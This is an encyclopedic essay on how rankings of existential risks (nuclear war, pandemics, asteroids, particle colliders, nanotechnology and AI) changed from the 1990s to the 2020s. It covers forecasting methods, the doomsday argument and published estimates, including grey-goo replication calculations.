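# How Rankings of Existential Risks Changed from the 1990s to the 2020s

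## What a ranking of existential risks records

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1990s, philosophers, scientists and forecasters have listed these risks and judged which are most likely, and the order has changed considerably. Molecular nanotechnology, the proposed method of building objects and machines by positioning molecules precisely, ranked at or near the top in the 2000s but has since almost disappeared from the lists. AI rose from one entry among several to first place. Climate change has stayed low in rankings of extinction risks.

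A ranking here is any ordering of risk sources by likelihood, whether its author wrote an ordered list or gave probabilities that imply one. Nobody can check a ranking against a record of past human extinctions. A change in the order may mean that people learned something about a hazard, that different people answered, or that they answered a different question. Telling these apart requires attention to definitions and to how each ranking was produced.

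### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the damage is "endurable" or "terminal". Existential risks are global and terminal: the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted moderate global warming, and even a world war fought with conventional weapons, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

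Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which no humans survive. The rest covers outcomes in which people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, or does comparable harm worldwide, but that humanity may survive. Quantifying global catastrophe requires choosing a threshold, and people choose different ones.

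A pandemic that killed a tenth of the roughly eight billion people alive would cause about 800 million deaths. The Black Death may have killed a similar share of the world's population. Such a pandemic would be a global catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but it would leave more than seven billion survivors, so humanity would be nowhere near extinction. It would be existential only if its aftermath permanently prevented recovery. A disease that could spread this widely but would be unlikely to reach the last isolated communities therefore belongs high on a list of likely catastrophes but low on a list of likely extinctions.

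Real forecasts show this pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a tournament on long-range risks. Some of the entrants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as reported by Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The last column is calculated from those estimates by division.

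| Source of risk | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 54 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 6 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | about 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |

The catastrophe column puts the risk from nuclear weapons at almost twice the risk from AI, while the extinction column puts the risk from AI at five times the risk from nuclear weapons. Natural and engineered pathogens also switch order. (The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information.) These changes in order don't reflect any new discovery. A historian who compared a catastrophe list from one decade with an extinction list from the next could easily conclude that concern about AI had risen, even if nobody had changed their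 mind.

### How people arrive at a ranking

The simplest kind of ranking is an author's ordered list. John Leslie, another philosopher, had catalogued the threats in 1996. Bostrom also put his scenarios of sudden extinction roughly in order of probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm claim. A list like this is good evidence of which risks its author had in mind and which he left out. It doesn't show how far apart the risks are, so the first might be ten times as likely as the second or barely more likely at all. The order also depends on how the author divides the risks. Bostrom listed nanotechnology twice, once for malice and once for accident, and disease twice, once engineered and once natural. Merging either pair could have changed the order even if his opinions had stayed the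 same.

Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* that a policymaker setting priorities may need to know only that one catastrophe is more probable than another, while an insurer needs the actual probability. They also distinguish ranking risks by likelihood from ranking them by worst outcome. A ranking by worst outcome ignores probability, and it cannot separate one extinction risk from another, since every extinction is presumably equally bad.

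Other authors attach probabilities, as the philosopher Toby Ord did in his 2020 table. Probabilities show how far apart the risks are and allow a direct comparison with a later table by the same author. But the way these probabilities are produced is a problem. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded each method on its rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. Individual judgement scored high on accessibility and very low on treatment of uncertainty. People are routinely overconfident, and more so when a figure carries their name. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, but few of the people who made these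 estimates gave any sign of having had any.

The same review found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion, including every source on AI. For asteroids and volcanic eruptions, researchers can count past events. A single table may therefore list a figure that relies on the geological record beside one that relies on a person's opinion, both given to the same number of decimal places. Estimates based on data can also disagree. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

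Surveys report the median of many opinions, so one eccentric answer has little effect. This helps if respondents judge independently, which is hard to arrange when they fill in the survey at a conference and mostly know one another. Turnover among respondents is a larger problem for studying change. If a field recruits people who already worry about AI, its median estimate of AI risk rises even if nobody has changed their mind. Medians also can't be reliably multiplied. A group's median probability that superintelligence (AI far beyond humans in nearly all intellectual work) arrives, multiplied by its median probability that superintelligence then causes extinction, can differ substantially from its median probability that both happen.

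A forecasting tournament fixes more of this in advance. The 2022 tournament gave 169 forecasters the same thresholds and dates, and had them work in teams and write out their reasons. Experts and superforecasters answered identical questions, so readers can compare the two groups directly. But nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for several decades, so for forecasts about years after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which entrants also earned points for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Hadshar reports that entrants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. She also reports that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may reflect only that they are a small group who talk a lot. Beard and colleagues had already noted that superforecasters do markedly worse on questions more than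 twelve months out. A single tournament also records estimates at only one date, so it can show change only if someone runs it again with the same wording.

All four kinds of ranking are weakened because the people who make them read each other's work. MichaelA (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, set out to gather every published figure in one place, partly because so many readers had seen only one source, an informal survey that Oxford researchers ran in 2008. MichaelA expected Ord's table to fill the same role for the next dozen years. With so few figures available, people anchor on them, and each new estimate that draws on an old one looks like independent confirmation. Most estimators also took up the subject because it alarmed them, so the sample is probably skewed towards pessimism. A database with dates makes changes easier to trace, but a dozen entries that agree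 may reflect only two or three independent opinions.

Rankings also differ in the period they cover and the outcome they count, so a small difference in rank, such as third place versus fourth, is uninformative. Only a large one, such as a fall from first place to no mention, needs explaining. Ord's table covers the century to 2120 and counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential; the tournament stopped at 2100 and, for extinction, counted only a population below 5,000. The extra years matter little, since at a constant annual risk, going from 78 years to 100 raises a small probability by a bit over a quarter. The period matters more when it ends before a technology is likely to mature. The superforecasters thought extinction by 2030 was ten times as likely from nuclear weapons as from AI, but extinction by 2050 was three times as likely from AI. Changing the outcome can have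 a larger effect still, as the ratios of 6 to 560 in the table above indicate.

### Four explanations for a changed order

A large change in a risk's ranking may reflect new evidence about the hazard itself. If so, there should be a dated finding, perhaps from an experiment, a sky survey or an outbreak, and estimates should then move in the direction it supports. Estimates from people who don't compile rankings should move too, including those of specialists who have never thought about extinction, because the finding is equally available to them.

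The chance that a technology causes extinction by 2100 depends on whether it arrives in time and how dangerous it is once it arrives. A change in the pace of development affects only whether it arrives in time. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When they were told to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour) would exist by 2070, their median rose to 1%. Someone who became certain that it would arrive by then could more than quadruple their estimate without learning anything new about the danger. If pace is the cause, estimates should rise when expected arrival dates move earlier and fall when they move later, while estimates that assume arrival should stay about the same.

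Rankings may also change because of community focus, meaning what the people who compile them choose to study, fund and discuss. In that case, these insiders should change their rankings first, and the timing should fit a new book, institute or funder better than any finding about the hazard. Outsiders should follow later or not at all. But insiders may also move first because they read the evidence first, and outsiders may follow because they defer to insiders, so neither observation is conclusive. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines a prominent thinker who gives a new hazard a 5% estimate. Others who have seen the figure settle near it, and 5% becomes the moderate position. Had the thinker said 0.1%, that might have become the norm instead. Agreement among outsiders therefore counts for much less when nobody can name the finding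 that persuaded them.

The remaining explanation is that the question changed. titotal quotes an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 912 college graduates. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. A follow-up gave respondents from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The new format and the examples lowered the estimate by nearly six orders of magnitude, far more than most of the historical changes to be explained.

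A ranking also reflects how its makers classify disasters with two causes. Tournament entrants who discussed how AI might cause a catastrophe mentioned bioweapons, nuclear weapons and self-copying nanomachines, all of which have had separate entries on other lists. A pandemic that AI made possible could be counted under AI or under pandemics. If a ranking changed because its makers started counting such cases under AI, the AI figure should rise as the pandemic figure falls, the total should stay roughly steady, and the change should disappear once both rankings use the same rule.

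These causes can operate together, and the best way to separate them is to ask the same people the same question twice, which rules out turnover and wording. A changed answer can still be hard to interpret. In a study of sea-level rise, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts for the same estimate two years apart and forbade them to look up their first answers. Beard and colleagues object that an expert whose answer changed may have learned something in the meantime, or may never have had a settled view and simply guessed differently. Asking for reasons along with the number helps, since an expert who has learned something can usually say what it was.

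## The 1990s: nuclear war, pollution and asteroids

### Leslie's catalogue

Leslie's *The End of the World*, published in March 1996, has the fullest list of extinction risks from the 1990s. *A Choice of Catastrophes*, by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, came earlier, although Leslie's publisher advertised his book as the first comprehensive survey. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes Asimov's as the first book-length non-fiction work to classify the whole range of possible existential catastrophes. Leslie's book is more useful for a history of rankings because it also estimates the total probability of extinction.

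Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering, reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) and reproduced its headings, which the table shortens slightly.

| Leslie's heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Risks already well recognised | Nuclear war; biological warfare; chemical warfare; destruction of the ozone layer; greenhouse effect; poisoning by pollution; disease |
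| Often unrecognised: natural disasters | Volcanic eruptions; asteroids and comets; an extreme ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other astronomical explosions; unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
| Often unrecognised: man-made disasters | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of some other technology that had become crucial to survival; a new big bang in the laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
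| Risks from philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism (roughly, the view that ethics is only about reducing suffering); the prisoner's dilemma |

Leslie's headings sort the risks by how familiar they were. He didn't list the entries in order of probability, so nanotechnology's place as third among the man-made disasters doesn't mean he thought it was the third most likely. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, complained that the book piled up scenarios without much attention to order or plausibility. In 2002, Bostrom also separated well-known threats from almost unrecognised ones, but he added that some of the gravest were among the unrecognised, and Leslie's headings don't show whether he thought so too.

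Leslie's emphasis is easier to see in *The end is nigh* (1996), an article he published a month before the book. He began with nuclear war, arguing that the bombs were still in place after the Soviet Union collapsed and that accidental war might be more likely than ever. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had taken a more hopeful view of the same events. In 1991 it set its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, at 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest from midnight it has ever been, according to Beard and Bronson. Leslie turned next to biological warfare, arguing that gene splicing could produce new diseases and that an aggressor's own vaccines might fail.

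Leslie gave more space to pollution, broadly defined, than to either kind of war. He thought ozone loss could be disastrous because nobody can shield the world's plants, animals and ocean plankton from the sun. He feared that warming would release methane, which would cause more warming. Together with chemical poisoning and habitat destruction, these changes might lead to environmental collapse. On disease, he cited myxomatosis, which killed 99.8% of infected rabbits when it first reached Australia.

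The article also mentions grey goo, the scenario in which self-copying machines consume the biosphere, but Leslie thought it was probably two or three centuries away. He considered full-sized computers the main near-term threat. They control nuclear weapons to a degree that governments keep secret, and they run information systems that might break down catastrophically. He added that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and that several suggested it might be good if computers then replaced everyone.

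Only this last worry resembles what later authors mean by AI risk, and part of the danger was that people might welcome their own replacement. Leslie was comparing when the two technologies would arrive, and some of the risk he attributed to computers would appear under nuclear war on another author's list, so it would be a stretch to cite the passage as an early ranking of AI above nanotechnology. His estimate covered five centuries, so grey goo could still add something to the total, but the same view of its timing would have put it close to zero on a list that stopped at 2100.

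### The doomsday argument

Leslie's estimate of the total risk depended heavily on the doomsday argument, an inference about humanity's future from the number of people born so far. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but didn't publish it. Leslie gave the first printed account in 1989, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*.

The usual analogy for the doomsday argument involves two urns, one with ten numbered balls and one with a million. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so it almost certainly came from the small urn. The doomsday argument treats a person's place in the order of human births as the number on the ball. Roughly 60 billion people have been born so far, so someone born now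 has an ordinary place in that order if humanity dies out soon, but an extraordinarily early one if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy. That person should therefore think early extinction more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests.

Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, works through a case with only two possibilities, a final total of 200 billion humans or of 200 trillion. Suppose each person should reason as if drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. The probability of any particular birth position is then one divided by the total, so the position people actually observe is 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

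odds of early extinction afterwards = odds beforehand × (larger total ÷ smaller total)

A prior probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplied by 1,000, these become odds of about 53 to 1, or 98%.

Leslie also started from 5%, his "guesstimate" of the chance of extinction within five centuries after he had considered the individual dangers. The doomsday argument persuaded him to raise it to 40%, which multiplied the odds by about 12.7, from 1:19 to 2:3. His own illustrations would support a far larger increase. He wrote that if humanity died out soon, about one in ten of all humans would have lived at the same time as his readers. If it survived for many centuries or colonised the galaxy, the share might be one in 10,000, or even less than one in ten million. One in ten is 1,000 times one in 10,000, and multiplying the original odds by 1,000 raises the 5% to 98%. Using one in ten million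 raises it to 99.998%.

Leslie gave no calculation for the 40%, probably because he thought the argument was weaker if the world is indeterministic. The urn analogy relies on the number of balls being fixed before anyone draws, so it fits less well if the total number of humans is not yet settled. Bostrom disagrees that indeterminism weakens the argument in this way. In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, Northcott observes that Leslie still accepted some shift towards early extinction in an indeterministic world, and that defenders of the argument have generally been reluctant to give precise figures. The factor of 12.7 therefore reflects how far Leslie changed his mind and can't be derived from population figures alone.

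The book gives a lower risk than the article. Leslie was inclined to put the chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of about 30%. The two estimates appeared within weeks of each other, so the gap between them suggests he held them loosely. Spread evenly over five centuries, 30% is about 7% per century, and the article's 40% is about 10%. But Leslie thought the risk was higher in the near future. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* quotes him in 1998 describing the next century and a half as "a period of grave danger", after which humanity would have an excellent chance of lasting for many millennia. On that view, most of the 30% falls before about 2150, so an even rate understates his estimate for the 21st century.

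### A higher total in the same order

The doomsday argument treats nearly all causes of extinction alike, because it uses only the number of people who will ever live. That number is the same whether nuclear war or disease causes extinction in 2050. If, for illustration, Leslie's 5% had consisted of 2% for nuclear war, 1.5% for disease, 1% for environmental collapse and 0.5% for everything else, raising the total to 40% would turn these into 16%, 12%, 8% and 4%. Each risk would be eight times as large, but nuclear war would still rank first. Reilly described the effect as an inflation of specific risks that people might otherwise dismiss at 1% or 2%.

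Timing makes a small difference, because a later disaster leaves a larger total number of people ever born, and the argument then raises its probability by less. If grey goo were three centuries away, about 130 million births a year would add some 40 billion people to the 60 billion born so far, and the boost would be about three-fifths of that for a disaster tomorrow. That could separate two nearly equal causes, but it couldn't move one from the bottom of a list to the top.

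The argument is harder to apply to the replacement of humans by computers. It requires a person to reason as if drawn at random from a group. If that group includes intelligent machines, a machine takeover wouldn't end it, and the argument would give no special reason to expect a takeover. Leslie thought this hardly mattered for the next few centuries, since there was little chance of machines that people would want to call human. Bostrom replied that many people who had thought seriously about the subject expected machines with human-level thought by the middle of the 21st century.

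The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a different version in 1993, which doesn't consider hazards. He assumed that the present is a random moment in the sequence of all human births, and concluded with 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion people are still to be born. Bostrom objects that this ignores everything else people know. Gott had used the same method to predict how long Stonehenge would last, but a member of a gang that had already loaded a truck with explosives to blow it up would be foolish to rely on that prediction. Leslie's version avoids this mistake because it begins with an estimate based on the actual dangers. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, a reply to Leslie, points out that a person's birth position shows only how to adjust prior probabilities, which have to come from somewhere else.

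Many philosophers don't accept the adjustment either. In *Doom soon?*, Tännsjö (1997) was sympathetic to the main thrust of Leslie's book but found the doomsday argument unconvincing. One major objection is that a person's existence is evidence for a large total, because a larger population gives each possible person more chances to exist. In Bostrom's example, this multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, which exactly cancels the doomsday shift and returns the estimate to 5%. For anyone who accepts this objection, Leslie's estimate is the unadjusted 5% rather than 40%.

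Bracewell objected to Leslie's refusal to combine the probabilities of the ordinary dangers, which Leslie had justified by saying that the total risk cannot exceed 100%. Bracewell answered that when someone faces several risks of death, standard actuarial methods give a combined probability for each year. An invented example shows that he was right about the mathematics. If each of the 23 non-philosophical entries in the table above had an independent 5% chance of ending humanity within five centuries, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.95 to the power of 23, or about 31%. The combined risk would therefore be about 69%, whereas adding the separate risks would give an impossible 115%.

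Real hazards are not independent, since a nuclear war might lead to the release of a biological weapon, and a proper calculation would need to allow for that. To do the calculation, Leslie would still have had to say how much each danger contributed. Because he didn't, nobody can divide his 30% or 40% among the causes, and the decade's fullest catalogue of dangers can't be used to rank them.

### Asteroids

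Researchers later produced evidence about the hazard itself for two of Leslie's entries, asteroid impacts and accelerator accidents. Later changes in the rankings should be judged against these two cases. Northcott uses an imaginary asteroid to show why such evidence should outweigh the doomsday argument. Astronomers discover a body that will reach Earth in days, and their measurements give a 50% chance of a collision that would kill everyone. After a few more hours of observation, they revise the chance to 75%. A sensible person would accept both figures and see no reason to adjust either for the number of humans already born.

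Asteroid research in the 1990s concentrated on bodies more than 1 km across. They rarely strike Earth, but they posed about 90% of the total risk from impacts, according to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023). That total covers all harm from impacts, and extinction risk is only part of it. *Internet of Spacecraft for Multi-planetary Defense and Prosperity* (2022) notes that a body would probably have to be much larger than 1 km to threaten the human species.

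A US congressional study led to a 1992 report on a proposed "Spaceguard" survey, and Congress later directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km within ten years. The same 2022 paper dates this mandate to 1994, while *Unconfirmed Near-Earth Objects* (2018) dates it to 1998. The later date fits the 2008 deadline given in *Modeling the Performance of the LSST in Surveying the Near-Earth Object Population* (2016), which also reports that astronomers reached the goal around 2010.

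To know that they had found 90%, astronomers needed a reliable estimate of the total. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) extrapolated one from 428 near-Earth asteroids detected by an infrared space telescope. It could do this because the telescope detected asteroids in the same way whether or not anyone had seen them before. The paper estimated that 981 near-Earth asteroids are larger than 1 km, give or take 19, and confirmed that searchers had met the goal. By 2013 astronomers had found about 900 of them, according to *The Population of Tiny Near-Earth Objects Observed by NEOWISE* (2013). That is about 92% of the estimated total, or between 90% and 94% given the margin of error.

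Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can work out whether it will hit Earth and remove it from the risk estimate if it will miss. Suppose the total impact risk before the survey was 100 units, with 90 from bodies larger than 1 km and 10 from smaller ones. If astronomers find nine-tenths of the large bodies and rule out a collision with any of them, the large bodies now contribute 9 units and the total falls to 19, even if nobody has found any small ones. Smaller bodies now account for slightly more than half of the remaining risk. This agrees with the 2023 paper's conclusion that most of the remaining risk lies with asteroids larger than 140 metres, which can cause serious local or regional damage.

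The risk of extinction probably fell further than the risk of lesser disasters, because larger bodies are easier to find. By 2013, astronomers had found about 90% of those above 1 km, about 25% of those 100 metres across, and probably less than 1% of those similar to the one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk that year, which was less than 20 metres across. The NEOWISE team's 90% figure covers only asteroids, as the team left near-Earth comets for future work.

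The current search is for smaller asteroids, and its progress is much harder to measure because estimates of their total number differ. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those larger than 140 metres by 2020. In 2018 astronomers had found more than 8,000 and estimated that another 17,000 remained, so about a third would have been found. But the NEOWISE team had estimated a total of only about 13,200, which would make the share about 60%. The total number of asteroids larger than 1 km is known to within about 2%, so there is much less room for dispute about the share found.

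The survey is a good example of evidence because finding a large asteroid on a collision course would have sharply raised the estimated risk. But it doesn't explain why asteroids ranked low in the first place. Bostrom had already placed them near the bottom of his list in 2002, about eight years before searchers reached the goal. The abstract of Leslie's *Risking human extinction* (1999) listed ozone loss, runaway warming and computers replacing humans among the possible threats, but didn't mention asteroids. The survey lowered the estimate of a risk that list-makers already considered small, and anyone who now wants to rank asteroids higher has to account for some 900 known orbits.

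### Particle colliders

The evidence about accelerator accidents is mostly theoretical. Leslie described two ways a high-energy physics experiment might destroy the world. In the first, empty space is stable only up to a point, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A violent enough collision would knock it out of that state, creating a bubble of altered space that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. In the second, a collision produces a lump of quark matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself until it consumes the Earth. Physicists call very small lumps of quark matter like this strangelets.

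Strangelets became a public controversy in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to allay fears that the machine would create a black hole, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he then added, apparently as an afterthought, that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments brought a surge of media inquiries, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts.

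A panel of physicists that included Wilczek then examined the proposed disasters. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, dated September 1999 and published in a journal in 2000, they concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" all of them. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* sets out what a strangelet disaster would require:

- Stable strange matter has to exist.
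- Some strangelets with a negative charge have to be stable too. A positive charge would repel ordinary nuclei.
- The collider has to be able to produce one.
- The strangelet has to survive the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
- It then has to fuse with nuclei and grow in a runaway reaction.

Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. Since a disaster needs all five, a strong case against any one of them would be enough.

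The panel also made an argument that relied less on the theory of quark matter. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth and the Moon for billions of years. If collisions of this kind could start a runaway reaction, they would already have done so. The Moon's survival is better evidence than the Earth's, because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been consumed.

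Leslie had questioned this argument in his 1996 article. He wrote that cosmic rays would make only minuscule lumps in the upper atmosphere, where the lumps might decay before touching enough matter to grow. This objection does not fully apply to the Moon, which has no appreciable atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its surface directly. Strangelets that decay quickly enough would also be harmless in a collider, so his worry applies only to those that would last long enough to grow in the dense material around a collider but not long enough to get through the air.

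Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, reports that a second group of physicists had found a more serious gap, a hypothesis under which the Moon's survival would not be useful evidence about the risk. The group based its argument on stars instead. Strangelets produced in nature could destroy stars too, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how common they can be. Kent found possible flaws in this argument as well. In a revised version of its review, the Brookhaven panel acknowledged that all such limits would fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties. Leslie had therefore been right that the cosmic-ray argument wasn't conclusive, but Kent pointed out that these flaws did not affect the theoretical arguments.

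The first version of the review also misdescribed the limit derived from supernovae as a hundred million times lower than the collider's safety required. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that a risk a hundred million times that limit would have been consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. The panel had in effect compared its limit with near-certain destruction rather than with a safe level of risk. With six billion people then alive, a limit of roughly one in a hundred million still allows for about 60 expected deaths. The limit was an upper bound, and on theoretical grounds the true risk was probably far lower. In the revised version, the panel explicitly declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

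Collider reviews are less conclusive than the asteroid survey, and they have to be repeated. The Brookhaven panel wrote that black holes and vacuum instability should be considered again whenever a new machine reaches higher energies. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) cites a 2003 study by CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, of potentially dangerous events at its Large Hadron Collider. A further safety review followed in 2008. Leslie had put the vacuum disaster well into the future because even head-on collisions between cosmic rays had not reached the necessary energy, though some physicists thought that accelerators might reach it within two centuries. If an accelerator ever approaches energies beyond those of cosmic rays, past cosmic-ray collisions will no longer help physicists judge whether it is safe.

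## 2000 to 2008: nanotechnology at the top of the lists

In 1996 Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. By 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden human extinction, and in 2008 people surveyed at an Oxford conference ranked nanotechnology weapons joint first with superintelligent AI. By then, as in 1996, nobody had built a machine of the kind they feared. The case for worrying was an argument about what such a machine could do, and most of that argument dates from 1986.

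### Assemblers and self-copying

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described a machine he called an assembler. It would be smaller than most living cells and would follow a stored design to join molecules at exact positions. With raw materials and energy, it could build a wide range of objects, including another assembler. Drexler hoped assemblers would lead to cures for disease and goods so cheap that almost anyone could have them.

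*Engines of Creation* also explains why self-copying matters, in an example that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces. Drexler imagined a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium divides in good conditions, and ten hours contain 36 such periods. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles each time:

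2^36 ≈ 69 billion

Sixty-nine billion replicators made mostly of carbon would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. After another 30 doublings, about 18 hours from the start, they would weigh more than a tonne. After 106 doublings in total, a little over 29 hours from the start, they would contain more carbon than all living things on Earth combined.

This arithmetic assumes that replicators never run short of materials, energy or space. Drexler's example is set in a bottle of chemicals, and the chemicals would soon run out. Grey goo would require replicators that can feed on living things outdoors. Drexler thought these were possible too, and warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

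### How fast grey goo could spread

Nobody checked that warning in detail for fourteen years. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000), a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, described his calculations as a first attempt at a quantitative assessment. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Living matter is the obvious food because it supplies both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock contains little usable energy. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, so the biosphere's roughly 5 × 10^15 kg could become at most about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of carbon-based machines. Freitas estimated that the simplest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and would need about 100 seconds to copy itself. With nothing to slow them down, a single replicator and its copies could convert the biosphere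 in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Replicators drifting on the wind from one release point would need roughly a month to reach the whole planet. From 10,000 evenly spaced points they would need six hours, and from a million points 40 minutes. Distance would therefore delay an accident, which would presumably start in one place, far more than it would delay a planned attack from many points. A lack of sulphur could also make copying up to 41 times slower, because the machine designs that Freitas examined need much more of it than living things or rocks contain.

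Heat imposes the tightest limit on the replicators' speed. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, and the Earth can lose extra heat to space only by getting warmer. If the replicators worked fast enough to raise the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water, their last doubling would still take about 12 days. If they kept the warming to 4°C, the whole process would take about 20 months. Faster replicators would produce enough heat to be detected. Very slow ones might not outpace regrowth, which Freitas estimated would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year.

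These times are proportional to the assumed 100 megajoules per kilogram. Plants use about 38 megajoules per kilogram to fix carbon, and equally efficient replicators would need less than eight months instead of 20. Drexler had suggested that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design that came close.

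Freitas also considered replicators that float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. These could go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. As a defence, he proposed non-copying robots that would drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere, launched from a million sites with 88 kg of robots at each. He concluded that every scenario he examined would allow early detection and a successful defence. But early detection helps only if somebody has already built the defences, and these would require nanotechnology as advanced as the replicators.

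Freitas was more concerned about malice than accidents. He thought a machine able to digest every kind of living matter was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because it would need a long and deliberate design effort.

### Attack, defence and arms races

Bostrom argued that a destructive replicator would be much easier to make than an effective defence against it, such as Drexler's "active shield", a worldwide system of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. If the weapon came first, he thought, anyone who had it could cause extinction until a defence was ready. Regulation would be difficult in the meantime, because a replicator, unlike a nuclear weapon, might not require rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors can find.

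Freitas thought defenders would have some advantages. They could prepare in advance, they would not have to copy themselves and hide at the same time, and destroying a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. However, attackers could multiply quietly and then switch to destruction, after which only preparation would remain a full advantage. The preparation would have to be extensive. Freitas calculated that checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10^21 robots, with a total volume of around 1,000 cubic metres and a power demand of 10 gigawatts.

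Freitas and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Freitas assumed that both sides have equally good technology and that the defences are in place, while Bostrom worried about the years before that. For both, the danger depends largely on whether the weapon or the defence is developed first.

A working shield against terrorists would still leave the danger of war between states. Bostrom cites an argument that nanotechnology would be more unstable than nuclear weapons because each side would have overwhelming reasons to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. Fast self-copying would help explain both. If two rivals' arsenals double at the same rate, and one starts three doublings earlier, it has eight times as many weapons for as long as the race lasts. The side that is behind would fall further behind if it paused, and the side that is ahead may want to attack before its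 rival finds a way to catch up. Freitas's limits on heat and speed don't refute this argument, because it depends on how states would behave.

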